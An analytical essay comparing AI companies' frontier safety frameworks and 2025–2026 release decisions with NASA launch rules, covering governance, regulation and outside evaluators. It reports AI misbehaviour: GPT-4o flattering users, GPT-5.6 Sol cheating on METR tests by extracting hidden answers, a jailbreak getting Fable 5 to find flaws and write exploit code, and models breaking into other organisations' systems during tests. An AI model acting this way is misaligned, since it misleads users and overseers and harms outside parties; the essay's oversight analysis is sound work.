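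Google added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.1. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The analysis is more positive about the technical changes, including a higher security standard meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

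Meta's 2025 framework described a similar process. Research and product teams assessed the risk that remained after safeguards, and "a leadership team" then asked for more tests, required more safeguards or approved the model. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it, added loss of control to the earlier concerns about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version significantly more rigorous. Meta's board is still a weak check on a release that Mark Zuckerberg wants, since he is chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

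### When the tests are inconclusive

Anthropic used to have a rule much like the one in NASA's lightning standard. Under its 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

The 2026 policy instead asks developers for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. This standard still puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. But it is one of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to meet some of them anyway, and it promises to keep its current protections against its models helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

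Anthropic's threshold for automated research still leaves much to judgment. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if training runs normally become nine times as effective in a year, they would become 81 times as effective.

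Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress on a given day, but the word "plausible" lets Anthropic act before proving the cause. Anthropic also recommends "very high evidentiary standards" at this level, since AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence and could have manipulated it.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI, relayed a Financial Times report in November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. If the activated part was the threshold for automated research, any heavily redacted Risk Report on a model that reaches that threshold now needs an outside review.

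OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests. OpenAI has at least once treated doubt as a reason to act. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in a coming model. This precedent is useful, but OpenAI could abandon it more easily than a written rule.

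Google's 2025 framework built in a margin by setting alert thresholds that a model should trigger before reaching a dangerous level, much as NASA set its temperature limit for fuelling slightly above freezing. Choosing the size of that margin is difficult.

### Exceptions and changes

None of the four companies has published a procedure as formal as NASA's waivers, but each can make exceptions. OpenAI's chief executive can accept remaining risk, which works much like a waiver. Anthropic must record any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report and generally disclose it in a later report. The period a report covers can end 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so the public might hear of a departure about seven months after it began.

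The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Lawrence Mulloy had similar freedom when he decided that "addressing" the O-ring problem was enough to waive a launch constraint. Anthropic has checks that Marshall lacked, including the quarterly reports to the board and a roughly annual outside review, which examines whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

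Anthropic's rules are easier to change than NASA's lightning standard, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an alternative. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. There is no waiting period, so the board could change a threshold while a finished model was awaiting release.

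Some changes strengthened oversight. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 gave the Trust its power to request external reviews. Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Companies need to correct bad thresholds, but an outsider will trust a correction more if no release depends on it.

### When a rival releases first

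OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Weakening OpenAI's filters may help attackers even if the filters remain stronger than a rival's. Suppose a rival's filters stop 90 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI lowers its own figure from 99 percent to 91 percent. If OpenAI's filters always stop whatever the rival's stop, an attacker who tries both models will succeed 10 percent of the time before and after the change. But if the two sets of filters fail independently, the attacker's chance of success rises from 10.9 percent to 18.1 percent. To use the clause properly, OpenAI would need to know how far the failures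 overlap, and it probably couldn't find out without the rival's help.

Google's February 2025 framework stated that the company's adoption of the protocols in it might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework included a test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger could count for less if it already existed without the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the pledge had covered deployment as well as development. A footnote in the 2025 policy had already weakened it by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

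Anthropic must currently delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also made commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic's reason is that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". AI differs from spaceflight in this respect, as the replication of GPT-2 had already shown. A careful company that stops may also lose the ability to do safety research on the newest models.

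Every company can use this argument, which weakens it. Each must judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside and has a commercial reason to judge them harshly. The condition for a mandatory delay will also seldom be met. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead is hard to find.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company is. The old pledge was valuable because it gave employees who wanted a pause a written duty to cite, as a 53°F limit would have done for Thiokol's engineers.

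The table compares the companies' rules with NASA's. Entries marked "2025" come from the earlier Google and Meta frameworks.

| | NASA | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written certification | Every board member signs | Chief executive and scaling officer approve a Risk Report | Advisory group recommends, chief executive decides | Launch Review forum approves | Leadership team approves (2025) |
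| Right to vote no | Members can vote no, but the chair decides | Scaling officer must approve; board and Trust only in marginal-risk cases | Board committee can halt a release | Forum can withhold approval | Leadership team can withhold approval (2025) |
| Visibility of waivers | Exceptions go to the next review up | Noteworthy departures generally appear in a later Risk Report | Board committee can demand information | Aim to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks (2025) | No set procedure (2025) |
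| Rule for unclear evidence | Under the lightning standard, no launch | "Strong argument", as an industry recommendation | Advisory group can ask for deeper tests | Early alert thresholds (2025) | Leadership team can ask for more tests (2025) |
| When criteria may change | Lightning rules: with proof of equal safety | Any time, with board approval | Any time, with a review at least yearly | No fixed schedule; four versions since May 2024 | No fixed schedule; replaced in April 2026 |

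### How outsiders grade the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

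Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a capability threshold for pausing development. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit where several of the study's authors work, rated Anthropic at 35 percent, OpenAI at 33, Meta at 22 and Google DeepMind at 20.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, used a broader method for its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025. Eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including the companies' safety frameworks, the harms their products already cause and how much they disclose. Anthropic received a C+ (2.67 grade points), OpenAI a C+ (2.31), Google DeepMind a C (2.08) and Meta a D (1.10).

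The two groups disagreed about Meta and Google DeepMind, probably because one graded only documents and the other also graded conduct. Both ranked Anthropic first, but the policy they graded still contained the pledge to pause. Of the four frameworks, only OpenAI's has not changed since they graded it. A high score for a document also doesn't show that a company follows it, just as NASA's rule on reporting launch constraints did not ensure that anyone reported them.

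### Inspectors without a veto

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

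The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms in detail. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Someone can check each of these claims separately, as NASA did with individual faults on Artemis II.

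Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

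Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

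Access to informal conversation is important for inspectors. An inspector who saw only the charts from the space shuttle's top-level reviews would have missed the engineers' alarmed memos about the O-rings.

The announced terms cover what the assessors can see and publish but don't address whether they can delay a release. Their reports could still influence those who can, such as OpenAI's board committee, but only if the reports arrive in time. By the end of a four-month assessment, millions of people may already be using the model.

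OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and gives no government official the power to stop a model, though it does give outsiders a reason to ask for access.

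### The European Union

The EU has the strongest formal power of any outside authority. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

A company that signed must set criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for weak tests and uncertain safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risks meet those criteria. If they don't, it must fix the problem before going ahead, which can mean withholding or recalling the model. This is a no-go rule, but the company writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them.

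The European Commission can check that decision. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requiring a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act rather than the code, so they also apply to Meta.

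The Commission's power resembles grounding an aircraft more than refusing a launch, because it doesn't approve models before release. This power is useful for a model that runs as a service, but much less so for published weights. The power to restrict sales is also poorly suited to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

### State laws and proposals for a federal one

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and update its directors on those reports every quarter.

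The act gives no official the power to forbid a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be about $600 million.

A company can also limit what the law enforces by writing a separate compliance document. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a framework outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI published its own legal document in May 2026 and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). California may therefore be unable to penalise a company for breaking some of its best-known promises.

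The state can still go to court. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said 80 incidents had shown a "loss of control". A judge can order a company to stop doing something, but a lawsuit is a slow way to decide whether a model should be released next week.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this legal no-go rule and left a disclosure law closer to California's. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

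Some companies now want federal rules, though they disagree about how far these should go. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Mathur reports that regulators could then block a commercial release, or internal training or use, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

An earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic was more cautious. According to thezvi, Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and set "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model.

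OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies would agree on capability limits and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeded one. For the first limit, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

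It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Numerical limits would be more like launch commit criteria, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them with internal code.

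## Release decisions on unclear evidence, April 2025 to June 2026

Rules like these leave the hardest decisions to whoever interprets the test results. Between April 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several models despite doubts among their testers, their staff or outside reviewers. OpenAI withdrew one within days, and the United States government forced Anthropic to switch off another.

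### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched the update. Automated test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and chose to launch because the users had liked it.

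By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. One change in the update rewarded the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and OpenAI then judged the result partly by thumbs-up ratings. Both a more useful model and one that had only learned to flatter would do well in such a trial. The testers' unease was harder to measure, but it did not depend on what users enjoyed. OpenAI proceeded despite that unease, which, like Rockwell's advice about the ice in 1986, was neither a go nor a no-go.

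OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or based on impressions and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial stage for some launches, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. These changes put more of the burden of proof on those who want to launch. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's doubt must be to block a launch, or whether a tester could escalate it.

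Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and a current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised to do or whether anyone had done it.

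Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a particular fault, with the same chance of finding it each day. In six months they will almost certainly find it, but in one week they have only about a 21 percent chance. A clean result after a week is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent. Automated tests and larger teams can partly make up for a shorter testing period, so the reports do not prove that OpenAI tested its later models less thoroughly. More testing time might not have prevented the problem with the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already had the relevant warning and gave it too little weight.

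### "Cannot rule out" as a rule

In May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed if it was unsure.

Anthropic announced that it was applying the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 even though it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know the model was risky. He said it wanted to "bias towards caution" because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

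The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Two people had to authorise access, and limits on outgoing network traffic would slow the theft of such a large file. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the safeguards if later tests showed the model was below the threshold. It ruled out a need for the next level of protection.

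A company that requires safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability lowers its effective threshold. Suppose the threshold is a test score of 70, and the tests are accurate to within 10 points. The company can rule out the danger only for models that score below 60, so in practice the safeguards start at 60. If the tests are accurate only to within 40 points, the safeguards start at 30, and nearly every new model needs them.

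Whether this is sensible depends on the loss from acting. As with a launch delay, acting is worthwhile if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is greater than that loss divided by the harm that acting would prevent. In an invented example, that harm is 100 units. If adding classifiers means losing 1 unit, they are worth adding whenever the chance is above 1 percent. If the only effective response is to withhold the model, which means losing 30 units, the chance has to be above 30 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent should add the classifiers in the first case and release the model in the second.

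Anthropic had an easier decision because it did not have to choose between caution and releasing Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the safeguards when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, and they were ready when Opus 4 was. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic would adopt safeguards it might not need, but not that it would hold back a finished model.

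### The survey of sixteen employees

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests had become much less useful. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains how the company judged whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic had planned to use a set of research tasks to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. In one task, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental software around it, more than twice its result with the standard setup. Anthropic said the model was in a "gray zone".

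The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive based their decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Eleven thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Three thought it more likely than not that the model could do so with those improvements, and two said it already could.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

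METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects that figure. Anthropic told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something else. METR concluded that the accurate result was fifteen people below 50 percent and one with no direct answer.

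The form was a bigger problem because its lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have produced the same result, and that chance is too high to rule anything out. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction what the decision was about, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, because its earlier research had found that developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

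The follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction, since Anthropic did not report asking any of the eleven whether they had misunderstood the question. METR considered this a minor issue and, from the summaries it received, saw no reason to think anyone had been strongly pressured.

In a review completed in late April, METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it approved the release.

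In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi similarly thought that Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and could not be relied on for the next model.

The decision had less practical effect than the dispute suggests. If the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the policy would have required security measures that Anthropic was already using and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic prepared such a report anyway because it did not want its compliance to depend on a subjective judgment. But it planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, so outsiders could not check the argument beforehand.

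The weapons evidence also had problems. In one trial, people with PhDs used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in the instructions. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8, so a model had to be much more helpful to set off the warning. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, too many to set off the warning under either limit.

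However, the groups had different amounts of time. Those using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Because groups with more time averaged fewer failures, these averages don't show which model helped most, or how few failures a group would have with several weeks.

Anthropic declined to use another biology test as strong evidence of safety, partly because comparing each model with the last could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which standards slip gradually. Diane Vaughan calls much the same process the normalization of deviance.

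### One model, two releases

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, and the model had saturated the company's cyber tests. Anthropic therefore had to rely on judgment to decide who should have a skilled hacking model. In spring 2026 it gave its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

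On 9 June it released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had the company's strictest safeguards so far. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic now used two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose absence limits the development of new weapons. In the June system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as being at CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

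Those two findings can both be true. A state laboratory that already employs the rare experts could work much faster with a model that cannot replace them. If so, a model can be seriously dangerous without crossing CB-2, and staying below that threshold is not very reassuring. Anthropic also revised this threshold in May, only about a month before the release, though the timing does not prove that it did so to suit the model.

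According to SOCRadar, a security company, Anthropic widened Fable 5's biology safeguards beyond a narrow set of questions about weapons, citing concern about well-resourced attackers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the questions that Fable 5's classifiers block. When Anthropic released a successor in September, it again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards (Anthropic).

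The judgment on automated research had meanwhile become easier. In February, Anthropic had expected that models could soon cross AI R&D-4. In June, it reported that Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, was well below the level of its human engineers. The judgment was probably easier partly because Anthropic had since rewritten its policy, and the new threshold was much harder to reach than replacing one entry-level employee.

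### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government order that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The Department of Commerce had imposed it as an export control, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

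The order cited national security but gave no details, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the trigger as a report from researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to phrase requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

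Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which may be able to produce worse than the report showed. Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small.

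Anthropic also argued that, whatever the details of the case, recalling models over a single narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model resist every attempt to bypass its safeguards. A standard that nobody can meet decides every case in advance, as would a demand for the flight record that NASA could not have had before Artemis II. Anthropic wanted to be judged instead on whether anyone had found a technique that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, and reported that thousands of hours of testing had not produced one.

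The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company's own list of promises included earlier government access to important new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about successful attacks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

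The export control had much the same effect as a recall, but neither side had a written criterion for using it. Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no agreed way to rate how serious such a bypass was, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four questions:

- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools?
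- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find the technique?

The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first question. But the draft gives no scores at which a government should order a model off the market, and a company that had just lost its main product for 18 days helped write the draft. Both are reasons for someone without a product at stake to set those scores before the next dispute.

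### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

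GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
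| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all of them. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

Suppose a company's framework required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. The best estimate would put the model below that threshold if cheating counts as failure and above it otherwise.

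The burden of proof matters as much as the scoring. If the company has to show with 95 percent confidence that the model is below 40 hours, it can barely do so under the standard method, because the interval ends at 40. If evaluators discard the cheating attempts, the interval ends at 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the company could not show that the model is below any threshold anyone is likely to set. If objectors instead have to show that the model is above 40 hours, they fail under both methods, because the intervals start at 5 and 13 hours. A threshold set on this measure is incomplete unless it specifies how to score cheating and who has to prove what.

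Agreeing in advance to use the standard method, which counts every cheating attempt as a failure, would at least stop people from choosing the number they prefer. But this method can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It also makes a model look less capable the more it cheats, even though skill at finding hidden source code is itself a reason for concern.

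METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test results supplied by OpenAI instead of the horizon. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. This judgment seems reasonable, but it is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR reported that the staff had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

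METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A threshold based on the number of observed incidents would have trouble distinguishing a safer model from a more deceptive one, since either could lower the number.

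### What unclear evidence led to

In each case, the company went ahead, added safeguards as a precaution, restricted the release, or had to withdraw the model. Some cases involved more than one of these outcomes.

| Decision | What was unclear | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Whether testers' unease outweighed good metrics | Went ahead, then withdrew |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Whether it could help novices make weapons | Precautionary safeguards |
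| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher | Went ahead, with an extra risk report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | How much harm its hacking skills could do | Restricted release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Whether the model could replace rare weapons experts | Precautionary safeguards for Fable 5, restricted release for Mythos 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | How serious the bypass was | Withdrawal on government orders |

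Anthropic can argue that precaution worked. It applied safeguards to Opus 4 before anyone had shown they were necessary, and a year of practice with them presumably helped when it released a more dangerous model. It widened Fable 5's biology safeguards although it judged the model had not crossed the higher threshold, and it kept the less protected version from the public. METR criticised the evidence on Opus 4.6 in detail but agreed with the conclusion. The lack of a known catastrophe adds little to this argument, just as 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

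There is a case that companies interpret their thresholds to permit release. All of these models reached users in some form, and neither withdrawal happened because a company found that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. When the research tasks became too easy for Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on a survey, and when five of the responses counted against release, it asked those five people to explain their answers. It also made the warning limit in the virology trial harder to reach and replaced the research threshold that it expected models to cross soon. Each step had a plausible reason, but so did each step in accepting the O-ring damage.

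Anthropic itself estimates both the chance that a model is dangerous and the losses from releasing or withholding it, and it counts its own lost sales more reliably than harm to strangers. The record does not show bad faith, however. Anthropic published most of the facts that its critics use, including the original survey answers, and it sometimes did more than its thresholds required. A company can also consistently add inexpensive safeguards at a 10 percent chance of danger and still release the model at the same chance.

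Both accounts predict that a company will add safeguards when they are ready and affordable, so most of these decisions give little reason to prefer one account over the other. A better test would be a finished model whose safeguards were not ready, because the company would have to either miss its release date or conclude that the threshold did not apply.

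## Holds, restarts and a cancelled release, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed holds on the training, testing and internal use of their models, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model. Most of the holds came before any release gate because the harm also occurred before that stage. Over the summer, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests.

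Such tests are risky partly because testers switch off a model's safeguards to see everything it can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the safeguards on the company's public models would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Anthropic had tightened its security in the spring and moved about 150 product engineers to that and related work. But it admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

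More testing before release might not have revealed the problem. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a company that did 1,000 test runs would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing no such incident. This figure is rough because one partner built all the exercises in which the incidents happened. The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

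### Four holds

| Hold | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A model's unwanted actions during internal use | Employees' access to that model | Not published | New tests, training and monitoring |
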